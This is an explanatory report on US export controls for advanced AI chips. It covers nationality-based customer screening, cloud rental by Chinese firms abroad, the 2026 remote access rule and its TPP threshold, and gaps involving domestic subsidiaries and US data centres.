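# Loopholes in Screening AI Computing Customers by Nationality

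## Why and how AI computing customers are screened by nationality

Compute is the processing power of the chips that train and run AI models. A company can buy it by installing chips in a data centre, or rent it from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted foreign access to the most powerful of these chips, including Nvidia's H100 and its newer Blackwell series. A few American companies lead the market for these chips, so US rules about who may have them affect buyers almost everywhere.

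A seller of AI computing has to work out a customer's nationality, which largely decides whether the sale needs a government licence. Nationality can be judged by where a company is incorporated, where it has its headquarters, its owners' country, its staff's citizenship, or where the chips are. These tests often give different answers for the same customer. A company can be incorporated in Delaware and have a parent in Shanghai and servers in Malaysia, and its treatment then depends on which of those facts the current rule uses. Customers that count as American face light checks or none.

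### What the controls are for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issued the first of these controls on 7 October 2022. They stopped Nvidia, AMD and other American designers from selling their best AI chips to China. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an early analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, treated them as a landmark in relations between the two countries. The leading aim, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, was to keep China out of advanced AI by keeping the chips from it. The official worry is chiefly military. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the latest rule in the series, refers to weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (It also writes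 "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules wrote "Artificial Intelligence", following an executive order.)

A seller cannot see any of these uses at the time of sale, but it can see the buyer's country, or at least the buyer's paperwork, so the controls use nationality as a proxy for intent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained in 2023 that the controls assume a high risk that advanced technology sold to anyone in China will end up with the military, because of Chinese policies such as "military-civil fusion", which ties civilian industry to the armed forces. The proxy is crude because it catches a Chinese firm with no military business and misses an American shell company that buys for a military laboratory.

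Security has not been the only purpose either. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, points out that the Trump administration has traded on its power over licences. It kept access to Chinese rare earth minerals partly by suspending newly expanded export rules. The strictness of the screening has therefore moved with diplomacy as well as with the perceived threat. The main measures, in order, are these:

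- 7 October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of advanced chips and of equipment for making them.
- 25 October 2023: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updates those controls, which from November also cover foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.
- 2024: The Commerce Department proposes that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and announces in May that it will not enforce it.
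- 30 September 2025: BIS extends its blacklist, the Entity List, to companies that listed organisations own by half or more; Federal Register (2025) records a suspension from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026.
- 12 January 2026: The House of Representatives passes the Remote Access Security Act, on the use of chips over a network.
- 15 January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau.
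- 31 May 2026: BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) tells exporters that the headquarters test still applies.
- 19 November 2026: The remote access rule takes effect for overseas data centres with large Chinese customers.

### Exports, sanctions and why the law starts with foreigners

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology. *Part 734* of the EAR, which sets their scope, defines three events that can require a licence. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country.

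Sending a server from California to Singapore is thus an export. If the buyer ships it on to Malaysia, that is a reexport. If the Malaysian owner then sells it to another firm in Malaysia, or keeps it but puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer. The EAR cover all three because they apply to US-origin items wherever they are, and to some foreign-made items that depend on American technology. Goods that pass through Singapore on their way to China count as an export to China. Trucking the same server from California to Virginia is not an export, reexport or in-country transfer.

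Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, even though nothing is shipped. This rule makes an engineer's nationality matter, but it concerns know-how, and someone who only runs a program on a rented chip has not received the chip's design.

Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. For advanced chips, the main sensitive destinations are Macau and Country Group D:5, the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

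Sanctions are a separate system run by the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). OFAC embargoes certain countries and bars Americans from dealing with people and companies that it names. Much of its power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president declare an emergency and block transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Sanctions cover services, so a cloud provider that rents chips to a sanctioned customer violates them even though no chip moves. Providers therefore have a strong reason to check customers' names against OFAC's lists, but this check is much narrower than screening by nationality.

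Export law applies only when an item crosses a border or goes to a foreign recipient, and the emergency powers apply only where there is a foreign interest. A sale between two companies in the United States normally involves none of these. Tan notes that even when the buyer is the subsidiary of a foreign parent, the sale is not an export, and BIS has no authority to regulate it as one. The foreign parent may amount to the foreign interest that the emergency powers require, which is one reason why proposals to screen cloud customers have relied on those powers. The light treatment of domestic customers therefore follows from the limits of the statutes and does not imply a judgment that those customers are safe.

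### From the chip maker to the person at the keyboard

Nvidia designs its chips, a contract manufacturer makes them, and a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo mounts several in each server. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia or the server builder. Others buy through a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, and the many small resellers that those distributors supply around the world (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

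The largest buyers are easy to identify. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Oracle and Meta together accounted for a little over half of Nvidia's data centre revenue in one quarter, according to Nvidia statements collected by Epoch AI, a research group. But most of these companies rent their chips out, so identifying the buyer does not reveal who uses the chips.

In answers to exporters' questions in January 2025, BIS acknowledged that different parties may own a data centre's building, guard it, own the servers, control the logins and use the compute. A cloud provider may rent space in somebody else's building and sell through resellers. The person using an account may not work for the company that holds it or live in that company's country. American export rules place duties on only some of these parties.

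| Link | Outside the United States | Inside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer or server builder | Must establish the destination and the buyer's headquarters and parent, and follow up warning signs | No routine identity check; liable if it knows that the buyer plans an illegal export |
| Distributor or reseller | Same duties for each reexport or in-country transfer, whatever its own nationality | Same as for the designer or server builder |
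| Data centre or cloud provider | Since 19 November 2026, must investigate who owns and controls its large customers | No identity check under export rules |
| Account holder | No general check on the individual who logs in | No general check on the individual who logs in |

The duty on sellers depends on what the EAR call "knowledge". Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller later does with chips, Avellar and Grunewald write, unless they know that it means to divert them. Under BIS guidance, a seller must inquire into "red flags" in a transaction and may not avoid information in order to remain ignorant. These inquiries are the core of what the trade calls know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Foreign resellers are liable as well, and BIS can fine them on its own authority. However, arresting them requires an indictment and an extradition, and inspecting their records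 may be impractical without help from their own government.

For years, rental was the link with the fewest duties because the EAR apply to goods, software and technology, and BIS considered cloud computing a service. It treated the customer, not the provider, as the exporter. When a user in Shanghai logged in to a chip in Virginia, nothing that the EAR covered had left the country. CSET added in 2023 that providers did not have to record where their customers were or which chips they used.

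CSET did find one legal power that might apply. BIS can restrict what "US persons" do to support certain activities abroad, including American citizens anywhere, permanent residents, US companies and anyone located in the United States. This power is weak because it doesn't cover foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and because a provider that doesn't have to identify its customers will seldom have the knowledge required for liability.

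Washington has tried several ways to strengthen this link. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites the Commerce Department's proposal, under an executive order on cyber threats, to make cloud providers vet their foreign users. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over foreign persons' use of controlled items through the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The November 2026 rule needed no new statute because it applies to chip shipments. Shipping advanced chips to a data centre now requires a licence if the shipper knows the centre will rent large amounts of compute to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

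### Three things that people call loopholes

Critics of the controls use "loophole" for conduct that the rules permit, conduct that they forbid but nobody detects, and conduct whose legality is disputed. Each calls for a different remedy, since a new rule can close a gap in the law but will not stop people from forging paperwork.

Most of what people call the "cloud loophole" is permitted. In May 2026 Tan described Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips in third countries, and even inside the United States, as entirely legal. The US government may have left some of these gaps open on purpose. Tan suggests that unregulated rental let Washington see what Chinese technology companies were doing, kept customers with American providers and left a further restriction available for later. Official statements tend to blur the difference between legal rental and evasion. BIS (2026) presented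 the November rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions, although renting chips where no rule forbids it doesn't violate those restrictions.

Smuggling is the plainest example of forbidden conduct that goes undetected. In October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business, on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore under false end-user paperwork. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on tracking chips, uses this case to argue that the controls govern sales but do not verify where chips end up. Investigators pieced such diversions together months or years later from shipping and payment records. The paper cites an estimate that about $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. Such estimates are rough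 because successful smuggling leaves little evidence. More law would not help much. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the problem to BIS's small budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that even the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would be enough.

Disputed conduct is the hardest to classify, and the headquarters test shows how a dispute can arise even when no one hides anything. According to May 2026 guidance from BIS, a licence has been required since 17 November 2023 for exports to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever they operate. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved that requirement, for the most powerful chips, into its new worldwide system. Four months later BIS said that it would not enforce the new system, which left exporters unsure whether the older test still applied. BIS said a year later that it did. On that reading, a seller that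 shipped to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia in the meantime without a licence broke the law. The seller could answer that the requirement was in a rule that BIS had publicly set aside. BIS seems to have recognised the problem, since it allowed bona fide data centre operators, until further notice, to keep using chips they already had.

The November 2026 rule has led to a similar argument about rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that Chinese companies used remotely. Some of these projects may be the same kind of arrangement that Tan had called legal six months before. Until BIS or a court settles this, a rental from early 2026 could reasonably be classed as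 either permitted or disputed.

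## Renting chips abroad and the 2026 remote access rule

Remote access means using a chip over a network without possessing it. The customer sends its data and code to a cloud provider's data centre, where the provider's chips run the program, and gets back the result, which may be a finished AI model. A Chinese company that cannot lawfully import an H100 can get much of the same benefit by renting one, and until November 2026 American export rules seldom prevented this.

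### Why BIS did not count renting as an export

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion, a formal answer to a question about its rules, which concluded that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a provider running a customer's program does not transfer anything covered by the EAR. It also concluded that a company hosting a program on an American server does not export it if foreign users can use the program but cannot download it and receive no code or licence key.

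From October 2022, these opinions had an effect that BIS probably did not foresee in 2009. A Shanghai company could use a server in Jakarta without a licence, even though shipping the same server to Shanghai required one. But reversing the opinions outright would have been awkward. If using a distant chip counted as exporting it, American cloud providers would have to check, for every foreign login, which chip it used and whether that chip needed a licence for the user's country.

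### What Chinese companies have rented

A Wall Street Journal investigation, as reported by Tom's Hardware, found that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, rented access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta. Nvidia had sold the chips to Aivres, a server builder in Silicon Valley, which sold 32 racks of them to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million. Each rack holds 72 chips, for a total of 2,304. PC Gamer, also citing the Journal, adds that Indosat bought the servers only after securing INF Tech as a customer.

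The racks went to Jakarta, and lawyers considered the arrangement entirely legal, although PC Gamer wrote that the chips "made their way to China". Sending the racks to Shanghai would have been an unlicensed export. Another company in the chain, Aivres, has a parent that is one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese company that Washington blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers. That stake would be too small to meet even BIS's half-ownership test.

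Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, reportedly has a bigger arrangement. The Financial Times reported that Datasection, a Tokyo company, had won more than $1.2 billion in contracts from one large customer for a significant part of its 15,000 Blackwell chips. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the customer was Tencent and that it dealt with Datasection through a third party, according to a passage quoted by Wccftech. Barron's also named Tencent. When asked, Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, said, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable's account of the Barron's story.

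About two-thirds of this capacity belongs to a project in Australia. Lee and Chen, in *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster*, describe an agreement to buy 1,250 servers with 10,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a cluster in Sydney. The other 5,000 are B200 chips for a site in Osaka, Japan. According to a report reposted by MEXC, a weaker source than the others, the Osaka chips are priced at $272 million, and a three-year customer contract worth $406 million supports the purchase.

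The largest case became public in March 2026. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), which relays another Wall Street Journal report, describes a plan by TikTok's Chinese parent and the Southeast Asian firm Aolani Cloud to deploy about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia. The systems would hold roughly 36,000 chips and could cost more than $2.5 billion. Aivres was again the server builder.

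The evidence is stronger for the hardware than for the customers, because Datasection publicly disclosed its Sydney purchase, while only unnamed sources identified Tencent as a customer. However, Ishihara told Lee and Chen's publication that the cluster would serve one of the world's largest cloud providers, a description that fits Tencent.

### Who needs a licence now

BIS's rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, leaves the 2009 opinion formally in place and does not declare renting to be an export. It adds § 744.24 to the EAR, which requires the party that exports, reexports or transfers the chips to get a licence when four conditions are met.

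- The items are advanced AI chips or servers that contain them, or related software and technology.
- The party "knows", in the broad legal sense of the word, that a data centre will use them.
- That data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP, directly or indirectly.
- The compute will go to, or be for, a company that has its headquarters or its ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.

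Neither the nationality of the seller nor the location of the data centre matters to this test. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes restrictions on data centres in countries under US arms embargoes, but those destinations already needed licences, and what is new is the coverage of data centres elsewhere. In Datasection's Sydney project, for example, the server builder is Taiwanese, the buyer Japanese and the site Australian. BIS can still regulate the sale because it kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which makes foreign-made items subject to the EAR if they depend on certain American technology. The seller also cannot rely on the EAR's "de minimis" allowance, which normally exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. Morrison Foerster calls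 the result a "see-through" provision, because a controlled chip stays controlled after someone builds it into a foreign machine.

Because the test refers to the ultimate parent, Tencent cannot avoid it by signing through a subsidiary in Singapore. The words "directly or indirectly" cover intermediaries, like the third party between Tencent and Datasection. According to BIS, data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from a D:5 country or Macau.

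A data centre may have no Chinese customers when its chips arrive and take one on a year later. BIS treats this change of use as an in-country transfer. If a data centre begins to supply compute above the threshold to D:5 or Macau companies, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must obtain a licence, even if that party had no role in the original sale.

Data centres that already had such customers when the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence. Those that miss the deadline and continue the service "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance, subject to conditions.

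BIS will review each licence application on its merits, with no presumption of denial, so officials could still approve or refuse applications involving Tencent and INF Tech. BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users, saying they do not pose the same threat to national security.

The same rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the end customer is, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller files reports. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) gives an example of why officials linked remote access and diversion. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides compute to Chinese companies from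 data centres in Southeast Asia, and US officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China itself. An official who sees only the first shipment cannot easily tell whether the chips will be used for remote access or diverted.

### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

Total processing performance (TPP) combines how many calculations a chip can do per second with the length of the numbers that it calculates with. The formula is

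TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add operations that the chip can perform each second, in trillions. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length stops a designer from altering the score much simply by quoting speed at a different precision.

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, counting multiplications and additions separately, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. (Some of Nvidia's advertised speeds are twice as high because they assume the chip can skip zeros, which the TPP formula ignores.) It takes about 760 H100s to reach a total of 12,000,000. The Blackwell chips in INF Tech's racks have a TPP of about 40,000 each, based on Nvidia's published speeds, so about 300 of them are enough,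 which is a little more than four racks.

All the reported rentals are far above that.

| Deployment | Chips reported | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indosat, Jakarta (INF Tech) | 2,304 Blackwell, in 32 racks | 92 million | 8 |
| Datasection, Osaka (reportedly Tencent) | 5,000 B200 | 180 million | 15 |
| Datasection, Sydney (reportedly Tencent) | 10,000 B300 | At least 360 million | At least 30 |
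| Aolani Cloud, Malaysia (ByteDance, planned) | About 36,000 Blackwell | At least 1.3 billion | More than 100 |

The last column uses each site's full capacity, and Tencent may not have access to all of Datasection's capacity. But even a tenth of the Sydney cluster would be about three times the threshold.

Suppose a provider in Japan buys H100 servers, which hold eight chips each, to serve a Shanghai company that plans to use no other data centre. An order of 94 servers contains 752 chips with a combined TPP of about 11.9 million and needs no licence under § 744.24. An order of 95 servers contains 760 chips with a combined TPP of just over 12.0 million, and the seller needs a licence if it knows of the plan. If the provider were in Malaysia, both orders would need a licence because of the destination, unless the provider were American.

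One extra server makes almost no practical difference, but that is true at the edge of any numerical limit. The more important problem is that TPP measures speed and ignores time. A customer that rents 752 chips for a year gets almost twelve times as much computing done as one that rents 760 for a month, yet only the second rental exceeds the limit. The limit therefore does not cap how much computing a customer can do over time, though whether 752 chips are enough to train a dangerous model is a separate question.

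### What the rule leaves open

The threshold applies to each data centre separately. The exception is "linked" data centres, which an operator must add together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A customer could therefore rent 600 H100s at each of two unlinked sites, 1,200 in total, without either site reaching the threshold. If the sites belong to unrelated companies, neither operator need know about the other. No one in the chain is responsible for adding up what a single Chinese company rents worldwide.

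This gap is narrower for training one large model than for work that divides easily, such as answering users' queries with a finished model or running many small experiments. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, which works best over fast connections inside one building. Connecting separate sites closely enough to train across them would probably make them count as linked.

BIS's wording also leaves it unclear whether to combine different customers' compute. Its summary refers to compute supplied to "companies" from the listed countries, while its description of the control refers to "an entity". If two unrelated Chinese customers each rent 400 H100s at the same site, the first wording suggests adding their chips together and the second suggests counting them separately. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises the industry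 to address the threshold and the method of aggregation.

The recommender exemption depends on what the chips are used for, which can change within hours. ByteDance is the obvious hard case because it runs some of the world's most heavily used recommendation systems and also develops large AI models, and the same 36,000 chips could do either job. A provider can write a restriction into the contract, but it would need some view of the customer's workloads to confirm compliance. Cloud providers generally avoid looking at workloads, and customers pay them partly for that discretion.

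The scheme also relies on what the supplier knows about the end customer, and the supplier knows much less when several firms stand between them. It still does not cover chips in data centres on American soil.

### The dispute over authority and past rentals

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and the argument has some force. Export law has long depended on what a buyer will do with an item as well as where it goes, and the EAR already define a change of end use abroad as a transfer. On this view, a licence condition about remote customers is the same kind of condition as one about missile projects.

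The difficulty is that the end use is a service that BIS had twice said its regulations did not cover. When an operator in Osaka signs a contract with a Chinese customer, the chips stay in the same racks with the same owner. Treating the signature as a transfer is consistent with the wording of the EAR, but it uses controls on the chip to regulate a service that BIS had excluded. Wiley Rein's lawyers conclude that the rule materially narrows the old position but does not entirely overturn it.

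The 90-day clause looks like the weakest part legally. An operator that keeps serving a customer it had before November has shipped nothing and changed no use, so it is hard to identify which transaction needs a licence. That may be why BIS threatens such operators with future restrictions and does not say outright that they will be in violation. The threat is still serious, since a data centre that cannot buy the next generation of chips will soon lose its customers.

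Critics also object to the procedure. BIS issued the 132-page text as an interim final rule, which took effect before the public could comment. Johnson cites the American Action Forum, a policy institute, as saying that agencies often reserve this form for emergencies. A legal challenge on that ground would probably fail, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS invoked, exempts export control rules from the usual notice and comment requirements.

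BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) that they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Commerce issued the rule under its own authority, so who wrote it probably doesn't affect its validity. It could affect how well the rule works, since BIS staff will have to interpret and enforce a text that others drafted.

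The rule casts doubt on the legality of earlier projects that Chinese companies used remotely, and this is the dispute with the most money at stake. Morrison Foerster tells operators to assess their enforcement risk. A case against such projects might rest on a sentence in BIS's explanation of the rule, which says that a licence is already required for shipments "for entities headquartered in" D:5 countries or Macau. If "for" includes chips that a third party buys to serve a Chinese company, some rentals involved unlicensed exports even before the rule.

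The opinions of 2009 and 2014, on which the industry relied for years, weigh against that reading. BIS also describes § 744.24 as a new control, and there would be little need for one if the old rule already covered remote access. For an ordinary cloud provider with Chinese customers, the argument for legality seems much stronger. The case of a cluster bought for a particular customer is less clear. Indosat had its Shanghai customer before it bought the racks, and a customer contract reportedly supported the Osaka purchase. A prosecutor could argue that the chips in both cases were in effect destined for the Chinese company, although they were delivered elsewhere. The defence would answer that the rules then depended on the delivery address, and that BIS had ample time to say otherwise.

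### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been working on a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which Michael Lawler, a Republican representative from New York, introduced in 2025. He argued that China could "access our tech through the cloud" because controls on physical exports don't apply to remote access. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026.

The bill would let BIS require a licence for remote use without a shipment or a change of use to trigger the requirement. BIS could therefore regulate remote use of chips that were installed years ago or never left the United States. It would still have to write rules specifying which users, chips and purposes need a licence, and in doing so it would run into some of the same difficulties as in § 744.24, including where to set a threshold and how to check what a customer is running.

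A statute would also weaken legal objections to the November rule in future cases, but it could help defendants in cases over earlier conduct. They will argue that if Congress had to give BIS power over remote access in 2026, BIS did not have that power when Datasection signed its contracts. Senators who think BIS has already solved the problem with the November rule have less reason to vote for the bill.

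The Senate's text defines cloud services more narrowly than the House's, which could matter for the deals that prompted the bill. Renting a few chips by the hour through a website is a cloud service under any definition. A three-year contract for most of a purpose-built cluster looks more like leasing a factory, and a narrow definition might let a customer argue that the law does not cover it.

By mid-November 2026 the bill had passed only the House. Tang reported that senators were also considering other measures, including proposals to let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

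## Domestic customers and domestic subsidiaries of foreign companies

A Chinese company that loses its data centre in Osaka because of the November 2026 rule could look for one in Virginia, or set up an American subsidiary and rent in the subsidiary's name. American export rules generally don't prevent either. The Commerce Department once proposed checks that would have covered cloud providers in the United States, but under the definition it used, almost any customer with an American registration or address counts as American.

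### Who counts as a US person

That definition comes from Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, to make foreign hackers easier to trace on rented American servers. Under the order, a US person is any of these:

- a US citizen
- a lawful permanent resident
- an entity organised under the law of the United States or of any jurisdiction within it, including the entity's foreign branches
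- any person located in the United States

A customer has to fit only one of these descriptions to be a US person, and anyone who fits none is a foreign person. Registration in an American state is enough for a company, whoever owns it. A Delaware corporation is therefore a US person even if a Beijing company holds all its shares and every director lives in Beijing. Conversely, a separate subsidiary that Microsoft sets up in Ireland is not a US person, although a branch office there would be.

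The EAR use a very similar definition of "US person" to determine whom BIS can forbid to support certain activities abroad. CSET noted that this definition covers any company or data centre located in the United States, which would include one owned by Alibaba or Tencent. A broad definition suits a prohibition because it leaves fewer people free to help. Under Executive Order 13984, however, providers need not check US persons, so a broader definition lets more customers avoid the checks.

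### The 2024 proposal to check cloud customers

BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January, proposed binding rules to carry out the order, along with parts of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. The proposal came from an office that deals with foreign threats to information technology, a programme that BIS took on in 2022. Because it relied on emergency powers instead of the EAR, it could cover rented servers in Virginia.

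The main duty was a "customer identification program", under which each American cloud provider would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers who opened or kept an account and store the records securely. This would have been a large change. In comments on an earlier notice, companies told the department that providers normally asked for an email address and a payment method and collected no other data uniformly.

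Providers would also have had to tell Commerce when a foreign person used their servers to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the customer's name, address, phone number and IP address, according to the news site FedScoop. Providers could not have avoided the duty by ignoring signs of such training, because "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, as the law firm Gibson Dunn explained in *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. The proposal did not specify how large a model had to be to trigger a report. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model, with the Commerce Secretary setting the technical limits later.

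The third duty concerned foreign resellers, which buy computing capacity from an American provider and sell it on. BIS worried that they might keep no customer records and that American courts could not easily compel them to hand over any they had. The provider would have had to make its resellers verify their foreign customers, and to cut off any reseller that did not report foreign training runs. After an investigation, Commerce could also have restricted accounts from a particular country or from particular foreign persons.

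None of these duties covered customers who were US persons. If a Shanghai company and a Texas company had trained the same model on the same servers, the provider would have had to report only the Shanghai company. Executive Order 14110 separately required the government to collect information from companies developing the most powerful models, including American ones. But this relied on developers to report themselves, and the government had no cloud provider reports on American customers to check against what those developers said.

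The proposal extended the identity checks to foreign beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a customer, so a Delaware company that truthfully named an owner in Beijing would probably have faced a check. It was less certain that a training report would be required, because that depended on a transaction with a foreign person, and the company that signed the contract was legally American.

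The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports and the resellers' duties. The revocation did not cover his own 2021 order, so Commerce could still finalize the identity checks. Tan, writing in May 2026, treated such checks as something future legislation might introduce.

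### Chips on American soil

The November 2026 rule leaves American data centres free to serve Chinese companies. Although BIS's explanation refers to chips for data centres "wherever located", § 744.24 requires a licence only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and none of these occurs when the data centre is in the United States. Bringing in a server from Taiwan or Mexico is an import, and signing a Chinese customer later changes the chips' use within the United States, which is not an in-country transfer.

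BIS's summary refers to "overseas data centers", and its press release refers to "third countries". Tencent could rent 10,000 Blackwell chips in Virginia, more than thirty times the amount that triggers the rule abroad, without the provider needing a licence. The provider would still have to comply with sanctions law and the limits on what US persons may support.

Export rules also allow a Chinese company to own a data centre in the United States. CSET gave the example in 2023 of an Alibaba data centre in Virginia that buys controlled chips, and later rules have not changed this. The headquarters test that BIS confirmed in May 2026 covers only destinations outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The 2024 proposal defined an American cloud provider as any US person that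 offers the service, so Alibaba's American arm would have had to check the identity of Alibaba's Chinese customers.

The customer can also download the trained model to its home country. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the November rule deleted that category along with most of the Diffusion Rule's other provisions. A Shanghai company can now train a model in Virginia and download it without a licence under that category.

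American sites may matter indirectly when their operator also has sites abroad, because the TPP limit covers "linked" data centres together. For example, a provider might supply a Chinese customer with 500 H100s in Frankfurt and another 500 at a linked site in Virginia. Each site is below the limit, but together they exceed it. If BIS counts the Virginia chips, the next shipment to Frankfurt needs a licence, although the Virginia site alone would never need one. Operators have a reason to ask BIS whether it counts chips at American sites before the comment period ends in January.

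There is little public evidence that Chinese companies use American data centres. Tan thinks that they probably do but that they prefer data centres in other countries, because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. CSET noted that China's rules on cross-border data also encourage companies to store data and train models inside China.

In an August 2024 investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 50 tender documents in public Chinese databases and found at least eleven Chinese institutions that had sought restricted American technology through cloud services. Four named Amazon Web Services. Shenzhen University paid 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, for an Amazon account with access to A100 and H100 chips. Zhejiang Lab, which was developing a language model, planned to spend 184,000 yuan but told Reuters it had not made the purchase. Sichuan University bought access to OpenAI's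 models through Microsoft. The institutions that used Amazon went through Chinese intermediaries.

These are small purchases. At Amazon's 2024 list price of roughly $98 an hour for a server with eight H100s, Shenzhen University's money would have paid for about twelve days. A tender for an Amazon account also doesn't show whether the chips were in Virginia or Singapore, because the customer chooses a region when it uses the service. Tan attributes the eleven institutions' requests to clouds in third countries. The documents do show that state-linked institutions considered this route normal enough to advertise in public.

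All of this dates from before November 2026. Until then, Chinese companies had little reason to rent computing power in the United States. Tan argued in May that restricting only foreign data centres would push Chinese customers towards American ones. BIS has now restricted only foreign data centres, but the rule is too new for anyone to know whether Chinese customers will move.

An earlier condition avoided this imbalance. BIS can approve overseas data centres in advance as "validated end users", which lets them receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. According to a copy on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, the conditions let these centres rent out chips for running finished models, and would forbid this only if "equivalent restrictions" applied to computing in the United States. The November rule limited foreign sites without equivalent limits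 on American ones. The Remote Access Security Act could add them, since Tan reads it as covering both foreign and American data centres. However, the Act deals with use by foreign persons, and the EAR do not count a company incorporated in the United States as a foreign person. Unless Congress or BIS changes that definition, the Act might cover Tencent's own rental in Virginia but not one by its American subsidiary.

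### American buyers in five countries abroad

Nationality also helps American companies outside the United States. The new licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil exempts American recipients, regardless of the seller's nationality. Aivres would need a licence to repeat its sale to Indosat in Jakarta today, because Indosat is Indonesian, but it could ship the same racks to a Microsoft data centre there without one.

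The exemption covers only the licence requirement based on destination. If a Microsoft data centre in Malaysia rented 1,000 H100s to a Shanghai company, § 744.24 would still apply, and the November rule would require a licence for the chips.

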